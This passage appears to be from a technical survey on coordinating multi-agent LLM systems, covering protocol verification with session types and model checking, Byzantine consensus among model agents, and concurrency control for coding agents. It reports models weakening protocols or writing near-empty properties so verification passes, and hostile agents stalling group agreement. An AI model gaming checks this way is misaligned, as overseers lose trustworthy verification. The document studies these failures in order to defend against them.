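Session types describe a conversation as a type, such as "send an integer, receive a truth value, end", so that a compiler can check each party's program against it. In the multiparty version, a global type describes the whole conversation and projects to one local type per participant. Standard versions accept only some global types, because an agent that takes no part in a choice must behave consistently whichever way the choice goes. A protocol in which Payer pays after an approval and does nothing after a refusal could be rejected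 unless a message told Payer which had happened. ZipperGen adds that message automatically, so it can project every well-typed workflow.

Sikaroudi points out that session types are hard to apply to agents because the types assume that every party is a program a compiler can check, and a language model isn't one. His Concordat library therefore enforces the protocol while the model runs, and ZipperGen puts the model inside a single step of a program that follows the protocol.

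Deadlock-freedom also does not stop an agent from acting on an outdated fact. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions about the past. In its example, one agent tests a software patch, another checks its security, and a third, Committer, decides whether to merge it. Committer's condition requires that the patch passed both checks with no later failure, and that both results are for the version proposed for merging. If someone changes the patch after it passes the tests, the old result therefore does not count towards merging the new version.

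The condition can use only information that has reached Committer. If a later test has failed but the message reporting it hasn't arrived, the condition still holds and the merge goes ahead. Bollig proves that each agent's local evaluation agrees with the formal meaning of the condition, so this outcome is part of the design. The refund layer has an advantage here because it keeps one official record. Once it has committed a change, every later guard reads that change, even if some agents haven't received a message about it.

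### Searching every order of events

In TraceFix, Xia and colleagues have Claude Opus 4.6 first write a topology, which lists the agents, locks, channels and permitted message labels. The model then writes one process per agent in PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary pseudocode. Software translates the PlusCal into TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system moves between states, and a model checker called TLC searches the states that the protocol can reach.

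PlusCal has an `either/or` construct for steps with more than one possible outcome. If Reviewer may approve or refuse, the process contains both branches, and TLC combines each of them with every possible timing of the other agents' steps. As in ZipperGen, the result doesn't depend on what the model tends to answer. TLC checks four main properties:

- Two agents never hold the same lock.
- The agents never reach a state in which none of them can move before the work is done.
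- No agent still holds a lock when all have finished.
- No message remains unread when all have finished.

If a property fails, TLC returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure. The model receives this trace along with its own code and repairs the code.

One task shows why the trace matters. Seven agents write a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. In the first draft of the protocol, the analyst's process ended after handling one request from each researcher. TLC found a run of 97 steps in which the reviewer asked the fourth researcher for a revision, and the researcher sent the analyst a new request after the analyst had stopped. The researcher was then waiting for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The model replaced the fixed count with a flag that showed when each researcher had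 finished. After a second repair of the same kind in the reviewer's process, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

All 48 tasks in the benchmark eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. The first-attempt passes included 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with searches that ran out of time, three with syntax errors and one with unread messages. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution. The errors came from messages combined with retries and branches.

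### Limits of the search

TLC's result covers only the model it searched, which Xia and colleagues kept finite by setting limits. By default, a channel holds at most three messages, and TLC reports a run that would exceed the limit as a violation. They tested five of the tasks with the most channels at limits of three, five and seven. Four passed at every limit, but the fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out at all three, even with 300 seconds per run. Yet the paper reports that verification took less than 60 seconds for every task, so the manufacturing task presumably passed with a lower limit or a simplified protocol.

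A weakness of the method is that the model may remove retries or branches from the protocol when a search takes too long. The simplified protocol then passes, but it no longer describes everything the task requires. Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift and found signs of it in the hardest tasks. At the refund desk, a model could shorten the search by removing the case in which the bank declines a payment. The proof would be valid, but the desk would have no verified procedure for a declined payment.

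They also chose not to check liveness, arguing that some loops are legitimate because a reviewer may reject a piece of work any number of times. But if Reviewer and Intake exchanged questions forever, the desk would pass the check and still break rule 3. A limit on the number of questions, which code can count, would turn this requirement into a safety property that TLC could check.

### From the proof to the running agents

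Both methods prove something about a program, so the proof helps only as far as the agents follow that program. ZipperGen runs each agent in its own thread, which executes the projected program and calls the model only at `act` steps. The model can give a wrong answer, but it can't skip a message or wait for one out of turn. ZipperGen also saves messages and results, so a restarted run continues from the saved history. If a crash happened after the bank made a payment but before the result was saved, an idempotency key would still be needed to prevent a second payment.

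TraceFix puts each agent's verified process in its prompt. Because the monitor doesn't check the order of steps, an agent that sends a message too early or takes locks in the wrong order can cause a deadlock that TLC had ruled out. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in its process so that code could reject out-of-order steps.

For each of 15 tasks, they compared a protocol that had passed TLC's check with one that had not, both under the monitored design, in 270 runs with up to two injected faults. Verified protocols cut the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%, or from 42 runs in 135 to 19 if the runs were split evenly. Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest without faults, which fits the idea that TLC's search mainly finds errors in rare sequences of events.

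The comparison overstates the gain a developer should expect on a typical mix of tasks, because all its unverified protocols contained an error that TLC had found. In the full benchmark, TLC found no error in 30 of the 48 first drafts, and the repair loop left them unchanged.

The remaining 14.1% of runs got stuck even though their protocols had been proved free of deadlock within the search limits. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remain under the monitor to agents that departed from the order of steps. But the 14.1% also includes livelocks, which TLC doesn't check for, and the published total doesn't separate the two.

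A bad protocol can also do damage that doesn't show up in a count of deadlocks. In one of the rejected protocols, a developer could hold the lock on the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a test runner could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of the nine runs with this protocol deadlocked. But with two injected faults, the agents met 70.8% of their objectives on average, compared with 100% for the repaired version.

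ZipperGen removes the gap between the protocol and the agents' behaviour, but it is less flexible. If a tool fails in a way the workflow has no branch for, the local program has no alternative step. Xia and colleagues saw the same weakness in their mediated design. Bollig and colleagues give proofs and worked examples for ZipperGen but don't measure how much work such agents complete.

### Workflows that a model writes during the run

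ZipperGen's theorem holds for every well-typed workflow and TLC checks any program it is given, regardless of who wrote them. A model can therefore write a new workflow in the middle of a job and get the same guarantee a human developer would.

ZipperGen has a planner step in which a model writes a workflow. The model receives the job, the names of the available agents and a list of the actions they may use. Code checks the workflow's types and data flow, and ZipperGen then projects and runs it. By default, the workflow may use only the listed actions in a straight sequence, and the developer must permit any branches, loops or new actions. The generated workflow can't read the variables of the surrounding one, but its listed actions can still affect the outside world.

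Bollig and colleagues tested the planner on an arithmetic problem, (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − *x*), which the workflow had to split among three calculator agents. The instructions defined the whole result as 0 when *x* = 3, where the last term divides by zero. Each model had ten runs, five with *x* = 2 and five with *x* = 3, with up to eight attempts per run.

| Model | Runs with an accepted workflow | Runs with the correct result |
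|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters (ten runs each) | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 wrote a workflow that passed the static checks on its first attempt in every run, but four of its ten results were wrong. The incorrect workflows set only the division to 0, which gave −10. The checks couldn't catch this because the workflows were well formed and ran to the end. The models are old and the test is very small, so the rates mean little for current systems. But this kind of error would remain with any model, because the checks don't cover it.

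O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives the model far more control. An ordinary harness has a fixed orchestration policy, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the model's output. The model may ask for a tool, for example, but the harness decides what goes into its next context. In self-programmed execution, the model's output is itself a program that makes these decisions, and the harness just runs it:

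self-call(*prefix*) = eval(complete(*prefix*))

Here *complete* asks the model to continue a text, and *eval* runs the result as code. That code can call tools, choose what to keep in the context, start other agents and make the next self-call. O'Connor proves that a model whose output is run this way can install any computable orchestration policy. It could even write a fixed policy that binds its own later turns.

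O'Connor also built a programming language for this purpose, a dialect of Lisp named SPELL, and tested models that had never trained on it. On ordinary coding tasks, the models used it mainly to prune their context and combine tool calls, and they rarely started other agents. They did better when the task required other agents. GPT-5.4 had to set up three small games with copies of itself, and it correctly ran a sealed auction in 8 of 8 trials, a game in which each copy rephrases a sentence for the next in 4 of 8, and twenty questions in 7 of 8. When the copies had to run asynchronously, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 22 of 24. These results show that models can write coordination code, but O'Connor did not test whether the code followed any safety rule.

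Nothing checks a SPELL program for deadlock or for an order of steps, but the developer still determines which outside effects are available to it, such as reading or writing files. At the refund desk, rules 1 and 2 would hold whatever the program did, if its only route to the bank were a proposal to the refund layer. A timer outside the program would still have to enforce rule 3, because the program might never end a request.

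### A valid protocol that breaks the rules

A proof can guarantee only the properties that somebody asked the checker to prove. Consider this workflow for the refund desk, in ZipperGen's notation:

```
msg Intake(order, amount) -> Payer(order, amount)
act Payer: receipt = pay(order, amount)
msg Payer(receipt) -> Intake(receipt)
```

In this workflow, every message has a receiver, the types match and the work ends. It uses no locks and leaves no message unread. But Reviewer doesn't appear in it, so every payment breaks rule 1. A model that favors short workflows could easily write this one.

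A shop could have TLC check rule 1 as well, stated as the property "Payer pays only after Reviewer has approved the same order and amount." The next table applies the checks to four faulty protocols. Its entries follow from the checks' definitions.

| Protocol | ZipperGen | TraceFix's standard properties | Rule 1 as a property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer pays on Intake's word | Accepts | Pass | Fails |
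| Payer waits forever after a refusal | Can't express it | Fail: deadlock | Passes |
| Reviewer and Intake may exchange questions forever | Accepts, assuming that the loop ends | Pass | Passes |
| The desk refuses every request | Accepts | Pass | Passes, because there is never a payment |

The last row is an example of vacuity, a problem in model checking where a formula holds only because the situation it describes never occurs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that researchers found this problem more than twenty years ago. A simple remedy at the refund desk is to have the checker search for a run in which a payment takes place. If it can't find one, the check of rule 1 was vacuous.

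Some of these checks don't need a full model checker. Many agent frameworks store a workflow as a graph, so a developer can check whether any path leads from the start to payment without passing through Reviewer. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph from a framework's code and performs such checks before the agents run.

The result also depends on who writes the properties. If the same model writes the protocol and the properties, it can satisfy the checker with a property that requires almost nothing. This problem has appeared in code with machine-checked proofs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. With Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for simple coding problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made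 no formal promise about their result, and only 1.9% made one that referred to a condition in the separate specification.

A programmer can write a meaningful promise without naming the specification, and the example in the system's prompt did not call for promises of this sort. The results involved no cheating by the model and no error by the verifier, but 99.1% is not the share of programs proved correct.

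A promise that does refer to a specification can still be too weak. In an example by Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification defines a condition called `MaxCorrect` that accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. The verifier described in *Spec-Harness* (2026) even accepts a specification that consists only of `ensures true`, which every program meets.

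Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which requires every program to refer to its specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of problems. They treat this as only a rough measure of how often specifications miss the real requirement, because faulty tests or tools could also cause failures.

A model can safely write the protocol if someone else sets the properties it must satisfy and the model can't change them. Concordat uses a whole parent protocol as the fixed part. For every run of the new protocol, Concordat hides the steps that the parent doesn't have and tests whether the remaining steps form a legal run of the parent. This check rejected the `instant_refund` action in the earlier example. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) applies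 a related idea while the model is still writing, using session types to constrain which variants of a protocol it can produce.

Even a fixed parent protocol doesn't prevent every mistake, because Concordat puts few limits on new steps. Suppose a model adds an action `issue_voucher`, which is legal once the customer's identity is verified and leaves the request in the same state. The library hides this action, finds the usual sequence of identity check, proposal and human approval, and accepts the new protocol. The shop would then give out vouchers that nobody had approved. By Sikaroudi's definitions, the new protocol is still correct, since the parent protocol did not cover vouchers. The shop could prevent this by stating the property in terms of effects, for example "Nothing of value leaves the shop without an approval", and by listing every tool that the property covers. A person has to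 make that list and update it whenever the shop adds a tool.

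## Can models reach agreement when some members of the group are hostile?

A refund desk with one reviewer has no defence if that reviewer turns hostile. The shop could instead use several reviewers and pay only an amount they agree on. Suppose each reviewer proposes a partial refund for a scratched jacket, and they exchange messages until they all name the same amount. Computer scientists call this problem consensus. It is an especially clean test of coordination in natural language, because anyone can check whether the amounts match and theorists worked out decades ago what a rule in code can achieve on the same task.

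### How many hostile members a group can tolerate

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the standard result. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor, and a traitor may tell different people different things. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the one the commander sent if the commander is loyal.

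With three generals and one traitor, no method can guarantee that loyal lieutenants agree with each other and obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander ordered a retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because the messages are the same in both cases. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat after hearing "retreat" from the commander. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

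Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard and then follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If the commander is loyal, at most one of those reports is false. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. When the reports have no majority, the lieutenants all retreat by default.

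In general, *N* agents can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. A group needs at least four agents to tolerate one hostile member, seven to tolerate two, and 13 to tolerate four. Lamport and colleagues proved that no method works in a smaller group and described one that works in every group of this size or larger. But 13 agents with four hostile members may still fail to agree if they simply talk to each other, because they may not follow any such method.

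The bound also depends on what a hostile agent can do. If signatures prevent anyone from forging or altering a message, the problem can be solved with any number of hostile agents. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) recounts a result by Rabin and Ben-Or that 2*B* + 1 agents are enough if a hostile agent has to send the same message to everyone. The experiments with hostile agents described below impose this restriction, so a rule in code could tolerate more hostile agents in them than the 3*B* + 1 bound allows.

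Any such bound requires knowing a limit on *B*, the number of hostile members. Reviewers that run on the same model and read the same complaint may all obey an instruction hidden in it. *B* then equals *N*, the size of the group, and adding more such reviewers does not help.

### What groups of models achieve by talking

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number with a short justification and then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid agreement only if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another.

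The researchers first ran 600 games without any hostile agents, using groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of the games ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failures were stalls, in which the agents ran out of rounds, and few groups agreed on an invalid number. At the refund desk, a stall would break rule 3 but not rules 1 or 2.

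Merely warning in the prompt that hostile agents might be present made stalls more likely. With the warning, Qwen3-14B took about twice as long and reached valid agreement in 59.1% of games, compared with 75.4% without it.

A program could have won all 600 of these games in a single round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in that round. The agents would then all hold the same number, and it would be one of the starting values. The models failed at a task that was easy in principle because they never settled on such a rule or did not follow it.

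Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones on Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse. Most failures were again stalls, and the honest agents rarely agreed on an invalid number. But the design favoured stalls. The hostile agents' instructions counted reaching the deadline as a win and described a vote to continue as "usually best". With four hostile agents among twelve, the game could end early only if all eight honest agents voted to stop or a hostile agent joined them. The result is therefore weak evidence that a group would resist an attacker who wanted a particular number, such as a dishonest customer seeking a larger refund.

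Stronger models had looked better in earlier tests. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, July 2025) is a benchmark in which 4 to 16 agents in a network can message only their neighbours. Its problems include colouring and vertex cover, which Rachmut and colleagues later used to test prompts. The table gives the share of instances solved by each of five of the ten models tested.

| Model | Consensus | Colouring | Vertex cover |
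|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 5% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 21% | 13% |

The consensus task was much easier than the one in *Can AI Agents Agree?*. The agents only had to choose between 0 and 1, any common answer counted, and no agent was hostile. A group of copies that all answered 0 by default would have passed without exchanging a message. Identical answers would fail in a colouring task, where neighbours must choose differently, and this probably explains part of the gap between the columns.

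Grötschla and colleagues also read the transcripts and found that some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, while in others each agent assumed a strategy without telling its neighbours. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, which speeds up honest cooperation but would also help a hostile neighbour. When the researchers enlarged the network to 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never solved any of the tasks.

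More recent models still sometimes fail to agree, even when no agent is hostile. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 agents choose red or blue, with each agent seeing only its neighbours' choices. Half of the agents would earn £0.20 for agreement on red and £0.15 for agreement on blue, the other half had the opposite preference, and nobody earned anything without unanimity. Neither a better model nor a better network was enough on its own for agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, while six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up its preferred colour more readily when most of its neighbours chose the other one, but it failed in all 30 games in which the network consisted of nine tight clusters of four and the agents could not send messages.

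### Trimming the extremes in code

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether a small amount of code could help agents agree. Fifteen honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, had to agree on an integer from 0 to 50 while hostile agents tried to prevent it. In each round, every agent saw all the proposals from the previous round and nothing earlier. The honest agents' prompt told them to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. Some hostile agents pushed towards high numbers and others towards low ones to split the honest group.

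In the filtered version, code sorted the proposals and removed the *B* lowest and the *B* highest before passing the rest to an honest agent's model. Suppose *B* is 1 and the proposals are 17, 20, 21, 22 and 49, where 49 comes from the hostile agent. The code drops 17 and 49 and gives the model 20, 21 and 22. The average of all five is 25.8, which is higher than any honest proposal, while the average of the remaining three is 21. The filter also discards an honest proposal, 17, because the hostile one could be at either end of the list.

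Because there is only one hostile agent, every number that remains lies within the range of the honest proposals. If a remaining number were higher than all the honest ones, it and the number the code removed from above it would have to come from two different hostile agents.

The filter goes back to Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986). After trimming, their algorithm uses a fixed rule to compute the next value. With five agents, one of them hostile, it averages the three remaining numbers. Suppose the hostile agent sends 49 to some honest agents and 0 to others. Those that receive 49 compute 21, as above, while those that receive 0 drop 0 and 22 and average 17, 20 and 21 to get about 19.3. The honest proposals were up to 5 apart before the round and are now at most 1.7 apart.

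Dolev and colleagues proved that the gap between honest agents shrinks at least threefold per round in a group like this one, and at least halves per round in any group that meets the 3*B* + 1 bound. In this group, a gap of 5 therefore falls below 0.2 after three rounds. The guarantee holds for every possible behaviour of the hostile agents, as a coordination layer requires.

The test with models gave the following rates of agreement. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

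| Temperature | Hostile agents | Prompting alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

With 15 honest agents, the 3*B* + 1 bound allows up to seven hostile ones. Without the filter, the models failed well below that limit. Anand and Pappas point out that this does not contradict the theory, which guarantees only that some algorithm would succeed.

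### Why the filtered result is weaker than the theorem

Each figure in the table comes from only ten runs. A standard 95% confidence interval is 2% to 40% for one success in ten and 11% to 60% for three in ten, so the 10% and 30% success rates at temperature 0.5 don't show that four hostile agents did less damage than two. In further tests with two hostile agents, prompting alone succeeded in 20% to 70% of runs, depending partly on the number of rounds. The evidence for the filter's advantage is stronger, because the interval for ten successes in ten starts at 72%.

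Part of that advantage is unrelated to hostile agents. When the code always removed six numbers from each end, agreement reached 100% even in games with no hostile agent, compared with 60% without the filter. Trimming probably helps a weak model by showing it a short list of similar numbers, regardless of who sent the removed ones. An upper bound on *B* was enough, which helps a builder who doesn't know its exact value. On a second network, in which some agents had no direct link, the honest agents mostly agreed without the filter, and it added little.

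The hostile agents were also easy opponents. They did not know about the filter, and their instructions led them to propose extreme values, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could stay inside the honest range. In the example above, it might propose 17 in one round and 22 in the next to keep the others moving. The filter also kept working with more than seven hostile agents, which the researchers attribute to the weak attack. Another reason is that each agent broadcast one number to everyone. Under that restriction the relevant bound is 2*B* + 1, which 15 honest agents meet with up to 14 hostile ones.

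The largest gap is in the step after the trimming. The theorem covers agents that compute their next value by a fixed rule. Here a model read the trimmed list and chose the next value itself, so it could read 20, 21 and 22 and answer 35. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that this kind of departure is common in small models. He measured how eight of them revised their stated probability that a claim is true after hearing a peer's estimate. Across 73,080 exchanges, the models sometimes moved outside the range of the two opinions and sometimes moved away from the peer. In his simulations of large groups, four of the eight drifted into confident belief in false claims. The experiment used no trimming and concerned probabilities, so it does not predict how often a filtered game would fail, but it shows that a builder can't assume a model will average what it reads.

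Code could close part of the gap by rejecting any proposal outside the trimmed range. This would guarantee safety, because the honest agents would never leave the range in which they started, whatever their models wrote. The agents might still not agree, because one model could keep answering 20 and another 22. If code also computed the average, the theorem of Dolev and colleagues would apply, except to a final step that rounds all the agents' values to the same integer. The models would then do nothing after their first proposal.

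The success measure was also lenient, because Anand and Pappas counted a run as valid when all honest agents ended with the same number, even if that number lay outside the range of their starting values. A group that a hostile agent had pulled to 48 would have counted as valid.

### From integers to plans and text

Trimming works only on values that code can sort, such as refund amounts, and not on plans or reasons. Suppose three honest reviewers all want to give a customer 40 euros, one as cash, one as a voucher and one as store credit. With one field for each form of payment, their proposals are (40, 0, 0), (0, 40, 0) and (0, 0, 40). If code takes the middle value of each field separately, every field is 0 and the customer gets nothing.

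*Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) avoids this outcome by requiring the result to be a weighted average of the honest proposals, which in this example always adds up to 40 euros. This stricter requirement takes more agents. If proposals have *d* numerical fields, a group that exchanges messages in synchronised rounds needs at least max(3*B* + 1, (*d* + 1)*B* + 1) members to tolerate *B* hostile agents. With one hostile agent, the minimum is five members for three fields and 12 for ten fields. An average of several plans may still be a plan that nobody would want to carry out.

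Keeping the result within the range of the proposals can be a mistake. Suppose each of three reviewers sees a photograph of a different scratch, and each scratch justifies a refund of 5 euros. Every reviewer proposes 5, but the customer should get 15. Any rule that keeps the result between the lowest and highest honest proposals will set the refund at 5.

In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested a task with this structure on models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Four agents each held one private fact about the following week's workload and estimated how many workers each role would need. The median of their estimates was the group's decision, and the instructions never asked them to agree. For some roles, the right number lay outside the range of their first estimates. The agents ended close together and close to the right answer in 220 of 240 runs when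 they could read each other's explanations, but in only 8 of 240 when they saw only each other's numbers. None of these agents was hostile. Explanations carry information that a filter on numbers would discard, but they also give a hostile agent room to argue for a false figure. A builder therefore has to choose between a group that can pool what its members know and one that is hard to mislead.

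Some researchers have tried to limit the influence of hostile agents by turning text into scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which worker agents write answers and evaluator agents grade each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. Code then combines the grades with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' grades. As long as most evaluators are honest, a few that give full marks to a bad answer have limited influence on the result.

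Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use no separate evaluators. Each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers, discards a fixed number of the worst among those that score below its own answer, and revises its answer using the rest. They tested seven agents on 100 mathematics problems, with one hostile agent that always claimed full confidence. With every agent linked to every other, average accuracy stayed at about 54%. With an earlier method that relied on agents' self-reported confidence, it fell from 53% to 42%. The agents ran on two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

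These systems' guarantees cover the scores that agents give to answers, not whether the answers are correct. The proof by Lee and colleagues shows that an answer survives only if the agent rates it at least as highly as the worst answer from a reliable neighbour. A confident false answer can therefore survive if the scoring model scores it highly. The method also needs questions with one correct answer, which many refund claims don't have.

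Agents can also agree on less than the whole text. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), the group agrees on fields that code extracts from each message, such as a verdict and a list of evidence. At the refund desk, two reviewers who both approve 40 euros would then agree, even if they explain it differently. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) also allows looser tests, including a numerical measure of similarity in meaning or a model as judge. These tests accept different wordings of the same answer, but they could also treat "refund 40 euros" and "refund 14 euros" as equivalent.

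Even perfect agreement would not make a decision sound. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to delete a company's active backups. A classical consensus protocol would copy the command to every machine, and each would carry it out. Lamport and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 1982. They wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but did not try to define a bad plan because that was hard to formalise.

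The layer can collect the decisions of reviewers at the refund desk, so they don't need to reach agreement by talking. Each of three reviewers could submit a typed verdict and an amount without seeing the others' answers, and code could take the majority verdict and the middle amount. If one reviewer is hostile, the middle amount still lies within the range of the two honest ones. The hostile reviewer also can't tell its colleagues different things, because it sends one answer to one record. If the shop runs several copies of the layer, those copies have to reach consensus with each other, but they are deterministic programs, so they can run a classical protocol exactly as written.

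## What happens when several agents change the same state at once?

The refund layer can check a proposal in milliseconds, so it loses little by handling proposals one at a time. A coding agent, by contrast, may read dozens of files, reason for ten minutes and then write changes that depend on everything it read. If another agent edits the same repository in the meantime, both agents can do their jobs correctly and still leave the code broken.

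### Two agents in one repository

Yang, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many failures people blame on poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the methods that keep simultaneous reads and writes from corrupting shared data. Two of their examples involve coding agents.

In a lost update, agents A and B both open `utils.py` at the same version. A speeds up one function and B fixes a bug in another. Each writes back the whole file, so the second write erases the first, and neither agent gets an error.

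In one example of a stale read, agent A reads `utils.py`, finds a function called `f_A` and starts writing `main.py`, which calls it. While A's model is still working, agent B renames the function to `func_A`. A then saves `main.py` with a call to a function that no longer exists. The agents wrote to different files, so a rule against two agents editing the same file would not have prevented the error.

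The version check that prevents a double refund also prevents the lost update. It prevents the stale read only if it covers the files an agent has read as well as the file it writes.

The usual standard of correctness is serializability, which requires that running the agents at the same time give the same result as running them one after another in some order. The broken import fails this standard because neither order would have produced it. If A had gone first, B would have found the call in `main.py` and renamed it too, and if B had gone first, A would have used the new name.

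### Turns, locks and retries

Serial execution, which runs one agent at a time, meets this standard trivially but gives up the time that parallel work could save.

Two-phase locking lets agents work at the same time but makes them wait when their locks conflict. An agent takes a shared lock on each file before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing. Several agents can hold a shared lock on one file, but an exclusive lock prevents all other agents from locking it. In the common form, each agent keeps all its locks until it commits. Two agents can block each other, in which case a detector has to stop one and undo its work.

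Under optimistic control, each agent writes to a private copy without locks, and code records which files the agent reads. At commit, the code checks whether another agent has since changed any of those files. If not, the agent's writes take effect together. Otherwise, the code discards them and the agent starts again.

Both methods assume short transactions, but an agent's transaction is mostly model inference. Suppose agents A and B start together and each need ten minutes. A reads `utils.py` and writes `main.py`. B reads every file to find calls to `f_A`, then writes `utils.py`.

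With locks, both agents reach their writes after ten minutes. A needs an exclusive lock on `main.py`, which B has read, and B needs one on `utils.py`, which A has read, so each waits for the other. The deadlock detector stops B, A finishes, and B starts again. With optimistic control, A commits first, B's check fails because `main.py` has changed, and B starts again.

| Method | Time until both finish | Inference paid for | Result |
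|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Broken import |
| Serial execution | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Correct |
| Two-phase locking | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Correct |
| Optimistic control | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Correct |

Neither classical method saves time here, and both cost 50% more than serial execution. A ten-millisecond database transaction would lose only ten milliseconds.

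Longer transactions also hit more conflicts. Suppose changes by other agents to the files an agent has read occur at random times, on average once every 20 minutes. A transaction of *T* minutes then has an *e*^(−*T*/20) chance of avoiding a conflict. A ten-millisecond transaction hits one about once in 120,000 attempts, while a ten-minute transaction hits one 39% of the time and needs about 1.6 attempts on average. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents also read broadly, searching whole repositories at the start. If that doubles the rate of relevant changes, the ten-minute transaction hits a conflict 63% of the time and needs about 2.7 attempts on average.

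### Which database ideas carry over

Yang and colleagues conclude that builders should adapt database methods instead of copying them. The table shows where they think these methods fit and where they think redesign is needed.

| Idea | What carries over | What needs redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | Agents read often, and many can share a read lock | Locks last through inference, and builders must choose whether to lock a file, a function or something like a calendar slot |
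| Check and retry | Code can record what an agent read and compare it at commit | A retry discards minutes of work, so a rejection may need to explain what changed |
| Snapshots | An agent can read an old version while others write | Many environments keep no old versions |
| Rollback | Files and database rows can return to an earlier state | The agent's context has to return too, and nobody can unsend an email |
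| Transaction boundaries | A group of steps can take effect together | A model that marks the boundaries must understand transactions, while code that guesses them may split related work |

Not all systems of agents need serializability. Agents that debate a question, each working on its own arguments, can tolerate weaker rules than agents that edit the same codebase.

Yang and colleagues also argue that better models will not resolve conflicts by themselves, because the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, whatever the model. This holds for agents that keep changing shared state, but a capable agent might still fix a conflict before it causes a failure, for example by running the tests and repairing the import.

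Their estimate of how common the problem is needs caution too. They blame stale reads and inconsistent state for the misalignment between agents that makes up 36.9% of failures in the catalogue by Cemri and colleagues, but that category also includes problems no lock would prevent, such as conflicting goals.

### What to check, and when

Many coding systems give each agent its own git worktree, a separate working copy of the repository, and merge the copies at the end. Git reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines, but it would merge a renamed function and an outdated call to it without reporting one. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes to catch such cases earlier. Each worker declares its intended change, and code checks that the claim is compatible with the others before allowing the worker to write.

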